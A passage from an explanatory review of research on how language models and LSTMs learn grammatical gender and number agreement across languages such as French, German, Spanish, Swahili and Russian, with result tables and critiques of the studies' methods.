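Sukumaran and colleagues found that the transformer learned more slowly because of its learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The learning rate does not explain why the models did worse on feminine nouns, because they also did worse on them in the test on known nouns, which involved no additional learning step.

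The frequency of the test words is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers matched their lists of nouns, adjectives and participles across the genders. The overall frequency of each gender could still matter. French has more masculine nouns, and colloquial French often uses the masculine singular form of an adjective or participle where the rule requires another form, though Wikipedia probably contains less of this than everyday speech. Participles after *avoir* also usually keep the masculine form whatever the subject. A model that is unsure of a noun's gender will be right more often if it guesses masculine.

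Another possible explanation is a default rule, by which the model treats a noun as masculine until something indicates feminine. Sukumaran and colleagues connect their results to a 2019 study by Jaap Jumelet, Willem Zuidema and Dieuwke Hupkes, which found such defaults for number and gender. In the French data for condition A, the LSTM's accuracy on new feminine nouns fell by more than 10 points as the distance between noun and target grew, while its accuracy on new masculine nouns did not fall. This fits a default rule, since the model would return to masculine as it lost information about the noun.

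Frequency and a default rule may be two descriptions of the same thing, since a model can learn its default from the more frequent class. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested a parallel case in English, the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the next word's first sound. It gave three models invented word embeddings and varied the component that represents this sound. The models' choice of article shifted with it, but unevenly, in a way that matched the much greater frequency of *a*. Linguists have had a similar dispute about how people assign gender. *Fixed Suffix Dependency Ratio* cites Kilarski, who in 1997 called default gender a "dustbin category" and argued that a language's ordinary rules explain the gender of its loanwords.

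A default that applied everywhere should also have favoured masculine nouns in conditions C and D, but new masculine nouns had no advantage there. The difference may come from adjectives and participles, whose masculine forms have additional uses that *lequel* lacks, or it may come from learning from an article. The conditions can't separate these two explanations, because A and B differ from C and D in both the learning sentence and the test.

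Sukumaran and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 25 native French speakers, who saw one example with a made-up noun such as *couvirache* and then completed a sentence. They were 98.1% accurate on existing nouns but much less accurate on new ones. With feminine nouns and relative pronouns, accuracy was 62.9% in condition C and 52.8% in condition D. So people also favoured the masculine, but most strongly in the two conditions where the models did not. The tasks also differed, since participants wrote their own continuations while the models chose between two forms. The shared preference is therefore weak evidence that people and models learn gender in the same way.

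### Gender inside larger models

The models in the French studies are tiny by current standards. Researchers have also looked for gender in the internal workings of larger models, with mixed results.

Drechsel and colleagues studied German articles in six models with up to about 3 billion parameters. German uses *der* for the masculine nominative and also for the feminine dative and genitive. If a model chooses articles by rule, it should be possible to change the masculine *der* without affecting the feminine ones. The researchers calculated small changes to a model's weights that would make it replace one article with another for a single gender and case, then measured the effect on other combinations of gender and case.

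The changes often spilled over into combinations of gender and case they were not meant to affect. In a German BERT model, a change learned only from feminine nouns raised the probability of *die* in place of *der* by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, as intended, but also by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. The largest model, a version of Llama, was the only one that did not show the clearest form of spillover, but the study tested too few model sizes to establish a trend.

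Changes that involved the same two articles also affected many of the same weights. This overlap doesn't rule out an abstract gender category, because even a model that determined gender and case by rule would have to produce the word *der* at the end, and all uses of *der* could share that last step. The experiment is better evidence about how models produce articles than about whether they represent the gender of *Lampe*.

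Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found signs of a more general category. They split the internal activity of two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya 23, into many features and looked for those that most influenced classifiers trained to detect grammatical properties. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages from Llama 3, the classifiers' average accuracy across grammatical properties fell to 61%.

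A feature that works in so many languages can't depend on particular word pairs. It can't contain the gender of individual nouns either, because that differs between languages. "Table" is feminine in French (*la table*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*), so a model still has to link each language's nouns to the shared category. The classifiers also used activity summed over all the words in a sentence, so the gender they detected may have come from an article or adjective.

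*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) has a similar problem. Xiao and Li collected almost 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things, which excludes any influence from a person's sex. They put the nouns in simple template sentences and ran these through BERT-type models. They then subtracted the average feminine embedding from the average masculine one to get a direction that represents grammatical gender. The templates gave a cleaner direction than sentences from Wikipedia. But these embeddings also reflect the surrounding words, and the templates adjusted articles to fit the noun, so part of the direction may come from *el* and *la*.

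### German pronouns for people

*GRUFF* tests agreement between German nouns and pronouns. A typical item is *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends"), where the model should prefer *sie* ("she"). The items cover 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns (the established *er* and *sie*, and the recently coined *xier* and *en*). The seven models range from a small German BERT to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Each model's answer is the pronoun that gives the sentence the highest average probability per token.

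The models agreed almost perfectly on *er* and *sie* without any preceding context. Under the same conditions, they failed on the new pronouns, even after nouns and articles in gender-neutral forms such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*. Repeating a pronoun that an introductory sentence has already used for the same person looks more like copying than agreement. When the text also mentioned another person with a different pronoun, accuracy fell sharply for all four sets, and in most errors the models repeated the other person's pronoun.

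The failure on *xier* doesn't prove that models lack an abstract gender category. Such forms are rare in text, and German speakers have not agreed on which new pronoun goes with which new noun form, so the training text contains too little evidence for a model to infer a convention.

Success on *er* and *sie* also doesn't show that models store the gender of nouns. In *die Tierärztin* ("the female vet"), the article and the ending *-in* both mark the word as feminine, and the noun refers to a woman. A model could choose *sie* from any one of these clues. Pronouns can also match a person's sex instead of the noun's gender, as when German speakers refer to *das Mädchen* ("the girl", neuter) as *sie*.

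Stereotypes also influence which gender models choose. *GRUFF* reports that models sometimes chose a pronoun that did not match the gender of the noun and article, for example favouring the masculine for hairdressers and the feminine for cashiers. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that translation models often kept the masculine form of a stereotypically male profession even when the sentence contained *she*, but did not make the reverse error. In *GRUFF*, by contrast, accuracy across all items with an introductory sentence did not differ significantly between *er* (66.5%) and *sie* (63.2%). A masculine advantage in one of these tests may thus come from stereotypes about professions rather than grammar.

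## Is gender agreement harder for models than number agreement?

An and colleagues tested gender and number agreement in French on the same four models, and number was clearly easier. Later evidence is mixed. Large models score about equally well on both, and most published comparisons use different sentences, targets or languages for each feature.

### Four French models

Three of the models learned from the French Treebank, which has about 0.5 million tokens. One was an ordinary LSTM, and the other two also learned to build each sentence's syntax tree. The fourth was an LSTM trained on about 138 million tokens of French web text.

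With a single noun as the subject, An and colleagues measured how strongly each model expected a plural verb:

plural expectation = S(singular verb) − S(plural verb)

A positive value means that the plural is less surprising. All four models had positive averages after plural nouns and negative averages after singular ones. The researchers tested gender the same way, comparing feminine and masculine adjectives in sentences such as *Les dépenses sont importantes* ("The expenses are large"). Only the model trained on web text changed its preference depending on the noun's gender.

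An and colleagues think the most likely reason is that adjectives after verbs like "is" are rarer than main verbs. Almost every sentence has a main verb, so even a small corpus contains many examples of subject-verb number agreement.

But French also shows gender on articles and on adjectives next to the noun, and An and colleagues leave open why the small models did not learn from those examples. The reason may be that most nouns are rare in half a million tokens. If *dépenses* appears only after *les* or *des*, and never with an adjective whose form depends on gender, a model cannot learn that it is feminine. Number doesn't pose this problem, because *les* and the final *-s* show the plural in the test sentence itself.

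The two tests are therefore unequal, because only the number test gives the model a visible clue to carry forward.

Sukumaran and colleagues (2024) argue that gender is the more abstract category. The plural means "more than one", but nothing about expenses makes the noun for them feminine. This is a reason to expect gender to be harder to learn. Once learned, gender could be just as easy to use as number, because a noun's gender stays the same, while a model has to work out the number again in every sentence. If so, gender should be harder mainly for rare nouns.

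### Two nouns joined by "and"

When a French subject is two nouns joined by *et* ("and"), the adjective is masculine if either noun is. *Les prix et les dépenses sont importants* ("The prices and the expenses are large") is therefore correct, even though the nearer noun, *dépenses*, is feminine.

An and colleagues tested this rule with 24 sets of sentences. The three small models' preferences did not differ significantly between the four gender combinations. The table shows the preferences of the model trained on web text.

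| First noun | Second noun | Correct adjective | Model's preference | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | Masculine | Masculine | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Feminine | Masculine | Masculine | Masculine | −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 |
| Masculine | Feminine | Masculine | Not significant | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Feminine | Feminine | Feminine | Feminine | −1 − 2 + 1 = −2 |

A model that applied the rule would prefer the masculine in the first three rows. An and colleagues conclude that the models instead add up the features of the two nouns and give the second noun more weight. The invented scores in the last column show how this could produce the observed pattern. The first noun adds one point if it is masculine and subtracts one if it is feminine, while the second noun adds or subtracts two. Every sentence also gets one point to represent a general preference for the masculine.

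The models seem to treat number in a similar way. Their preference for a plural verb grew with the number of plural nouns, although *et* requires a plural verb even after two singular nouns. They still usually preferred the plural. The only French model that didn't was the small LSTM, and only after two singular nouns.

This doesn't necessarily mean that number is the easier feature, because its rule is simpler here. A model can choose the plural whenever two nouns are joined by *et*, whatever the nouns are. To choose the right gender, it has to use the gender of both nouns and the rule that one masculine noun makes the agreement masculine. With *ou* ("or"), French allows either gender after a masculine and a feminine noun. None of the models clearly distinguished *et* from *ou* in the gender test, so there is no sign that they had learned the gender rule.

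The model trained on web text did use sentence structure to identify the subject, though. In *Nous avons accepté les prix et les dépenses étaient importantes* ("We accepted the prices and the expenses were large"), only *dépenses* is the subject of *étaient*. In sentences like this, the model followed the gender of the second noun, whatever the gender of the first. When the same nouns came after *Je croyais que* ("I thought that"), both were part of the subject. If their genders differed, the model had no significant preference for masculine or feminine agreement, so it did not apply the masculine rule.

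An and colleagues also counted examples of the two rules in the French Treebank. They found 489 subjects with *et* that show number agreement and 74 that show gender agreement. Only 20 of the 74 combine a masculine and a feminine noun, and 19 of those 20 have a masculine adjective or participle. The small models therefore had very few examples to learn from.

Rarity is a weaker explanation for the larger model's results. Its corpus was about 276 times as big, so at the same rate it would contain about 5,500 subjects with mixed genders. The nearer noun may influence French speakers too. An and colleagues note that researchers have studied such effects in Slavic languages but not systematically in French. An and colleagues didn't test people on these sentences, so the model may be closer to actual usage than the rule suggests. A small preference for the masculine could also have gone undetected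 with only 24 sets of sentences.

### Four forms of a Spanish adjective

A fairer comparison would test gender and number agreement with the same noun and target. Spanish makes this possible because many of its adjectives have four forms, one for each combination of gender and number. In *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*, Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) used these forms in a Spanish version of SyntaxGym, an English collection of grammar tests. Six of the Spanish version's 26 test suites cover agreement between a noun and an article or adjective.

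One item begins *La tienda vende discos* ("The store sells records") and continues with a form of *usado* ("used"):

| Adjective | Gender | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *usados* | Correct | Correct |
| *usadas* | Wrong | Correct |
| *usado* | Correct | Wrong |
| *usada* | Wrong | Wrong |

*Usados* should be the least surprising of the four words to a model that has learned Spanish agreement. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also expect the forms with one error to be less surprising than *usada*, which has two. Only two of the 24 possible rankings meet both conditions, so a model that ranked the words at random would pass one time in twelve, compared with one time in two for a minimal pair.

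Other suites put more distance between the noun and the word that must agree with it. In *El piso está vacío* ("The flat is empty"), a verb separates them, and some versions add a relative clause. In *Los niños llegaron cansados* ("The children arrived tired"), the adjective describes the subject but follows an ordinary verb.

This design can separate gender from number, because comparing *usados* with *usadas* tests only gender and comparing *usados* with *usado* tests only number. However, the published results are averages over groups of suites, and the agreement group also includes verbs that agree in person and number. Across all 26 suites, the multilingual model XLM-R scored 78.50%, multilingual BERT 72.31% and BETO, a Spanish BERT, 67.92%. These scores also cover topics such as word order and negation, so they don't show whether gender or number agreement is harder for the models.

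Separate scores would still depend on the choice of nouns. In *discos usados*, both words end in *-os*, so the noun's ending suggests its gender as well as its number. *Llaves* ("keys") is feminine, but its ending shows only that it is plural. In a test with many nouns like *llaves*, the model would need to have learned each noun's gender, but the ending would still show the number.

### Noun classes in Swahili

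French and Spanish have only two genders. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, tested language models on Swahili, which has 18 noun classes by their count. Swahili verbs and adjectives take a prefix that matches the class of the noun they agree with.

In their example, *Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni nyekundu* means "The houses of these old scientists are red". The adjective *nyekundu* has the prefix that agrees with *nyumba* ("houses"). The ungrammatical version ends in *wekundu*, which would agree with *wanasayansi* ("scientists"). Every test sentence has a possessor, like *wanasayansi* here, between the subject and the word that must agree with it, and the possessor belongs to a different noun class from the subject.

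The researchers varied the length of the possessor phrase and whether the target was a verb or an adjective, which gave eight suites of 1,000 pairs. They generated the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of about 300 words. Ten people who said Swahili was their first language judged five pairs from each suite. The researchers kept a suite only if most judges chose the intended sentence in at least four of the five pairs. Two suites failed.

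On the remaining six suites, 18 multilingual models averaged 50.4% accuracy. The best, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 60.1% and was the only model significantly above chance on every suite. In the easiest suite, the target was a verb and the possessor was a single noun, and three models scored above 70%. Adding a word such as "these" to the possessor lowered average accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

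A model that scores near 50% may still know the noun classes. In the example, the wrong form matches the nearer noun, the possessor. If other pairs follow this pattern, a model that knew the class of every noun but agreed with the possessor half the time would score 50%. A suite without a possessor could help distinguish not knowing the classes from agreeing with the wrong noun, but Kryvosheieva and Levy did not include one.

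The same models averaged 74.1% in Basque, a language without grammatical gender, where the test covered agreement between auxiliary verbs and their subjects and objects. The gap between Basque and Swahili could mean that noun class is harder than number, but it may instead come from the amount of training text or from the sentence structures. Kryvosheieva and Levy could not find out how much Basque and Swahili text several of the models were trained on.

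The Swahili test doesn't fully separate class from number either. Swahili nouns change class between singular and plural, and the researchers required only that the subject and possessor be in different classes. Some pairs could therefore contrast the singular and plural classes of the same gender. All 18 models are older than Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models handle Swahili.

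### Averages over different languages

For newer models, MultiBLiMP has the largest set of separate scores for gender and number agreement. The table shows the average accuracies that Jumelet and colleagues report for each. The first four rows are base versions of multilingual models. Goldfish is a series of small models, each trained on a single language.

| Model | Finite verb, number | Finite verb, gender | Participle, number | Participle, gender |
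|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 87.4% | 91.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.2% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 85.7% | 80.9% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 82.7% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| Goldfish | 92.4% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 90.9% |

On finite verbs, Llama 3 70B scored 3.7 percentage points higher on gender than on number. But the gender average covers 34 languages, compared with 90 for number, and many of the additional languages may be harder for the model. For example, Llama's overall accuracy was only 56.9% in Erzya and 71.7% in Northern Sami, which both have number agreement but no gender.

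A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every language counts equally, that all 34 languages with gender pairs also have number pairs, and that Llama scored 91.1% on both features in those 34. If it scored about 85.2% on number in the other 56 languages, its average for number would be

(34 × 91.1 + 56 × 85.2) / 90 ≈ 87.4

This is the published figure, although in this example gender and number are equally hard in every language that has both. Gender could even be harder. If Llama scored 93% on number in the 34 languages and 84% in the other 56, the average for number would still be about 87.4%.

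The participle scores are easier to compare because the sets of languages are closer in size, 35 for number and 26 for gender. Llama's order reverses here, with a score 0.9 points higher on number than on gender. Gemma, OLMo and Goldfish also did better on number, by 1.1 to 4.8 points, while EuroLLM did slightly better on gender. These differences could still come from the languages that have number pairs but no gender pairs.

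The Goldfish results also suggest that the advantage for gender on finite verbs comes from the choice of languages. Each Goldfish model was trained on up to one gigabyte of text in one language, so the amount of text per language varies less than it does for a multilingual model. The Goldfish models had almost identical scores for gender and number on finite verbs. But they cover only 70 of the 101 languages, which may also have removed some of the hardest languages from the average for number.

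Faulty pairs may also affect gender and number differently. For finite verbs, Jumelet and colleagues could not confirm gender agreement in 12 of the 34 languages, or number agreement in 10 of the 90. If some of the supposed gender errors are acceptable sentences, the gender average is too low. This matters less for participles, because Jumelet and colleagues confirmed number agreement in 33 of 35 languages and gender agreement in 25 of 26.

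The kind of subject can also make a feature easier for models. Models preferred the correct sentence by a particularly wide margin in tests of person agreement. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that this is because first- and second-person subjects are usually one of a few pronouns. Gender and number agreement involve a much larger, open-ended set of nouns.

### Comparisons within one language

Comparing gender and number within the same language avoids the problem of unequal averages. Jumelet and colleagues publish very few scores that allow this comparison, because they report a feature separately for a language only where one model did significantly better than all the others.

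Icelandic allows a direct comparison on participles, where the Icelandic Goldfish model scored 98.8% for number and 99.0% for gender. The difference is too small to suggest that either feature is harder, and the model makes so few errors that a larger difference would be hard to detect.

Bulgarian allows an indirect comparison of gender and number agreement. Gemma 3 27B scored 100.0% on gender agreement with finite verbs and 99.8% with participles, but 99.2% on all the Bulgarian pairs together. Its combined score on number and person must therefore be slightly below 99.2%. So gender was not the harder part of the Bulgarian test for this model, though it made hardly any errors overall.

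*UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,696 minimal pairs in Urdu, including separate sets for number, gender and person agreement between subjects and verbs. Testing gender in Urdu can take more care than simply changing a verb ending, because the verb doesn't always agree with the subject. In completed actions with an object, the subject takes the marker *ne*, and the verb normally agrees with the object instead. If the object has the marker *ko*, the verb is usually masculine singular whatever the object's gender. A program that always matched the verb to the subject would label many correct sentences as errors, so *UrBLiMP* tests these constructions separately. The best of the 20 models tested, Llama 3 70B, averaged 94.73% over all ten topics in the benchmark, which also include case marking and word order.

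A Brazilian Portuguese test shows a much larger effect of gender. Wilkens, Zilio and Villavicencio (2023), in *Assessing Linguistic Generalisation in Language Models*, had BERTimbau Large, a Portuguese BERT, fill in a hidden word. They changed other words in the sentence to control whether the hidden word had to be feminine or masculine, and singular or plural. A linguist judged whether the model's guesses fitted the sentence. The table shows the share of correct answers for the model's first guess and for its ten most likely guesses.

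| Required form | Adjective, first guess | Adjective, top ten | Participle, first guess | Participle, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine singular | 78.00% | 92.00% | 17.86% | 50.71% |
| Masculine singular | 86.84% | 91.58% | 95.89% | 89.32% |
| Feminine plural | 87.18% | 88.46% | 100.00% | 55.00% |
| Masculine plural | 91.89% | 93.22% | 98.53% | 81.47% |

For adjectives, gender and number affected the accuracy of the first guess about equally. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower for feminine forms than for masculine ones, and 5 to 9 points lower for singular forms than for plural ones. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Wilkens and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 77.53%, which is lower than the accuracy for any of the four forms.

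For participles, gender affected accuracy far more than number did. Among the top ten guesses, feminine forms were 39 points less accurate than masculine ones in the singular and 26 points less accurate in the plural. Within each gender, singular and plural differed by at most 8 points. The feminine singular was the only form for which the first guess was usually wrong. But the test used just 13 basic sentences, and 5 correct answers out of 28 would give 17.86%, so this result may depend on very few examples.

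About 45% of the wrong answers in the participle test were participles that did not agree with the subject. The rest were other kinds of errors, which were possible because the model could suggest any word.

In Portuguese, as in French, the masculine singular participle may have an advantage because compound tenses use it whatever the subject. The participle stays masculine singular in *a menina tinha feito* ("the girl had made") but agrees with the subject in the passive *A escolha foi feita* ("The choice was made").

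The passive sentences also contain a clue to number but not to gender, because the verb just before the hidden participle is *foi* in the singular and *foram* in the plural, whatever the subject's gender. BERTimbau can therefore get the number right from that verb, but it has to use the subject for gender.

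## Do models learn agreement better in languages with richer morphology?

Clues like Portuguese *foi* and *foram* are much more common in some languages than in others. A language's morphology is the way its words change form, and linguists call it rich when many words change to mark features such as gender, number and case. Russian morphology is rich by this standard, while English morphology is poor.

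Mueller and colleagues expected rich morphology to help language models, because endings show how the words of a sentence fit together. The Russian word for "book" is *kniga* as a subject but *knigu* as a direct object, so a model can use the ending to identify the noun that the verb must agree with. English marks this difference only on pronouns, such as *he* and *him*. Many English verbs also show syncretism, meaning that one form has several grammatical uses. *Ate* goes with both singular and plural subjects, so a model usually can't learn anything about number agreement from a past-tense sentence.

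*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2025) examines the opposite idea, that rich morphology makes a language harder to model. The more forms a word has, the rarer each form is. English *blue* has one form, while its French counterpart has four: *bleu*, *bleue*, *bleus* and *bleues*. If the adjective occurs 1,000 times in each language's training text, each French form occurs only 250 times on average. In Turkish, a single root can have millions of forms. Arnett and Bergen still doubt that any language is inherently harder, because children learn complex systems early when the endings are regular and clear.

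Both ideas could be right, since endings might make agreement easier to learn and individual words harder to predict.

### Number agreement in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. They then tested number agreement on their treebank sentences and on the nonsense versions. For comparison, they trained another LSTM that could use only five words at a time.

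| Test | English | Italian | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81.0% | 92.1% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Nonsense sentences | 74.1% | 85.5% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Nonsense sentences, five-word LSTM | 58.2% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 85.7% |

English has the lowest score in every row. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that this is because English has poor morphology and many words that can be either a noun or a verb. They point out that people show a similar pattern, with attractors causing fewer errors in Russian than in Italian, and fewer in Italian than in English.

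The last row suggests another explanation. Limiting the LSTM to five words lowered its score by 16 percentage points in English but only 3 in Russian, so the Russian sentences usually have enough evidence close to the target. In the Italian phrase *un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile* ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), for example, the model has to choose the singular *giovanile*. The noun *film* is six words back, but the singular adjective *festivo* is only two words back. Rich morphology helps by repeating the number near the target. That makes the test sentence easier, but it doesn't show that the model has learned more about sentence structure.

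But the LSTMs also relied on more distant words. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, describes a follow-up study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that very few units in the network carry grammatical number over long distances. When they switched these units off, accuracy fell towards chance.

The overall scores also cover different constructions in each language, because the program found far more of them in Russian than in English. The only construction that appears in all four languages is two verbs joined by a word like "and", with the first verb's object between them. On the nonsense versions of these sentences, the LSTMs scored 86.7% in Russian, 83.1% in Hebrew, 82.5% in English and 78.5% in Italian, so they did better in English than in Italian. Their English score was much lower on the original sentences (67.5%),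 but some of those are ambiguous. For example, *needs* could be a noun after *if you have any questions or*.

A second construction, subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause, was tested in every language except Russian. On its nonsense versions, accuracy was 92.5% in Italian, 68.7% in English and 65.7% in Hebrew. Hebrew has much richer morphology than English but slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy doesn't consistently rise with morphological richness when the construction is the same. The English scores are imprecise because they are based on so few sentences.

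In Italian, the LSTM was close to human accuracy, 2.4 points below people on the original sentences and 2.9 points below them on the nonsense ones. Sentences that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model. For example, when a prepositional phrase separated a noun from a participle in a nonsense sentence, people chose the intended form 73.4% of the time and the model 71.1%. Gulordava and colleagues tested people only in Italian, so there is no human score for English to help show whether the English test is simply harder.

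### The same constructions in five languages

CLAMS allows a fairer comparison because it has the same seven constructions in every language. It too tests only number. Mueller and colleagues trained LSTMs on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, with five training runs for each. The table gives the average accuracy of these single-language models.

| Construction | English | French | Russian | Hebrew | German |
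|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 100% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Short coordination | 94% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Long coordination | 76% | 85% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63% | 74% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 60% | 71% | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| Within an object relative clause | 89% | 99% | 95% | 100% | 74% |
| Across an object relative clause | 55% | 52% | 60% | 56% | 81% |
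| **Average** | **77%** | **83%** | **85%** | **88%** | **90%** |

The hardest construction overall is agreement across an object relative clause, as in *Les professeurs que le chef admire parlent* ("The professors whom the boss admires talk"). Scores near 50% could come from guessing or from matching every verb to the nearest noun. If the two nouns have the same number in half the sentences, a model that always matches the nearest noun would get *parlent* right half the time and *admire* right every time. The French and Hebrew scores in the last two construction rows are close to this pattern.

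The German models are much better than those for the other languages at agreement across the clause but worse at agreement within it. Averaged over the two constructions, they score 77.5%, about the same as the Russian (77.5%) and Hebrew (78%) models. The German models seem to match verbs to the first noun more often, which helps with the verb after the clause and hurts with the verb inside it. Their higher overall average comes from the other constructions, especially long coordination.

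### A correlation based on five languages

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether accuracy rises with morphological complexity. They measured complexity with an index based on the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammatical features:

complexity = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Each f is a feature of the language's morphology, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and n is 27 or 28. They compared the ranking of the languages on this index with their ranking by accuracy, using Spearman's correlation:

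ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of languages, and d is the difference between a language's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Language | Rank by complexity | Rank by LSTM accuracy | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| German | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| French | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Russian | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hebrew | 5 | 4 | 1 |

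The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. If accuracy were unrelated to complexity, a correlation at least this high would occur about 26% of the time.

Without German, the two rankings are identical and the correlation is 1.0, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Four languages have 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 times, and only if the researchers had decided to leave German out before they saw the results. If they could instead drop whichever language fit worst, 17 of the 120 possible orders of five languages would give a perfect match, which is a chance of about one in seven.

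The correlation also depends on whether the test sentences begin with a capital letter. Capitals helped the French models most, and they raised average accuracy by 6 points in English and 1 in Russian. French moved from fourth place to first, and the correlation across all five languages fell to 0.2. Leaving out German now raises it only to 0.4, instead of restoring a perfect match. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the capital letter replaces some of the help that morphology gives.

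They also suggest several reasons why German might be an exception. German marks case largely on separate words, such as articles and relative pronouns. In *der Senator, den die Tänzer mögen* ("the senator whom the dancers like"), *den* marks the senator as the object of *mögen*. German also capitalizes all nouns, which makes them easy to identify, and its word order differs from that of the other languages. Mueller and colleagues did not test these explanations. The complexity index may also be a poor measure of what helps with agreement, since it covers unrelated features such as how a language forms negatives.

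### Why multilingual BERT shows the reverse

For multilingual BERT, accuracy falls as complexity rises. A dash means that the model's vocabulary had none of the verbs needed for the test.

| Construction | English | German | French | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 95% | 100% | 70% | 65% |
| Short coordination | 100% | 97% | 100% | 91% | 80% |
| Long coordination | 92% | 100% | 98% | 73% | – |
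| Across a prepositional phrase | 92% | 95% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 88% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 70% |
| Within an object relative clause | 83% | – | – | – | – |
| Across an object relative clause | 87% | 93% | 86% | 55% | 67% |
| **Average of the five complete rows** | **93%** | **91%** | **80%** | **68%** | **68%** |

The correlation between complexity and these averages is −0.9. A correlation at least this negative would occur by chance one time in 24.

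Something other than morphology may be the cause. The two lowest-scoring languages, Hebrew and Russian, are the only two that don't use the Latin alphabet. Multilingual BERT has a single vocabulary of about 110,000 tokens for all its languages, and much of its training text is probably in Latin script. Mueller and colleagues think this leaves too few tokens for the many word forms of Hebrew and Russian. Splitting words into pieces is also less useful in Hebrew, where grammatical forms often differ inside the word rather than in an ending. The amount of training text also differs between languages, unlike in the LSTM experiment.

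### Artificial versions of English

Any two real languages differ in more than their morphology, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, avoided this problem by creating variations of English. They used a program to add endings to the words in a treebank of English newspaper text or change the word order. For example, *they say the broker took them out for lunch frequently* became *theykon saykon the brokerkar tookkarker theyker out for lunch frequently*. The ending *-kon* marks a plural subject, *-kar* a singular subject and *-ker* a plural object. A verb takes the endings of its subject and object.

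The researchers removed one verb from each sentence and trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. The LSTM could read the words on both sides of the gap. The table shows how accurately it predicted the subject's number.

| Endings on nouns and pronouns | Free word order | Verb-object-subject | Object-verb-subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added endings | 88.6% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
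| Number only | 96.0% | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| Number and role, with one ambiguous ending | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Number and role, all endings different | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Endings clearly helped, and models identified the subject's number almost as accurately with ambiguous endings as with unambiguous ones. Ambiguity reduced accuracy more for objects. With free word order, accuracy was 98.7% when all the endings were different, 93.6% with one ambiguous ending and 86.1% when the endings showed only number.

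English nouns already show number with the plural *-s*, but the number-only endings also showed the model which nouns to consider. The program put these endings only on the subjects and objects of verbs. In *brokerkar took theyker out for lunch*, *lunch* has no ending, so the model can ignore it. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from singling out the subjects and objects.

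This is good evidence that clear endings can help a model find the subject, but the experiment leaves out most of what makes rich morphology hard to learn. The artificial endings have no exceptions, while a Russian noun's endings depend on its gender and declension. The LSTM also built each word's representation partly from short sequences of letters, so it could recognize *-kar* on a word it had rarely seen. A model that stores each word form as a separate unit, like the LSTMs tested on CLAMS, cannot do this. Since Ravfogel and colleagues trained the LSTM directly on the agreement task, the results also don't show how much a language model would learn from predicting words.

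Word order alone also had a large effect. With no added endings, subject accuracy was 95.4% when the order was subject-verb-object and 90.6% when it was subject-object-verb, where the object often comes between the subject and its verb. This gap is about as large as the one between French and Hebrew on CLAMS. Differences between real languages that look like effects of morphology may therefore come partly from word order. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an earlier study that found much lower agreement accuracy in Basque, which has rich morphology, than other researchers had found in English.

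### Does unequal training data explain the difference?

Arnett and Bergen compared how well models predict text in general, rather than agreement in particular, in agglutinative and fusional languages. In agglutinative languages such as Turkish, each ending usually carries one feature, so the plural and the object case have separate endings. In fusional languages, one ending can carry several features. In Russian *knigu*, for example, *-u* marks both the singular and the object case. English, French, German and Russian all count as fusional, so this comparison cannot explain the differences between them.

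Using 1,989 small models that each learned one of 252 languages, Arnett and Bergen found worse perplexity in agglutinative languages. The gap remained after they accounted for model size and the number of training tokens. They then tested three possible causes:

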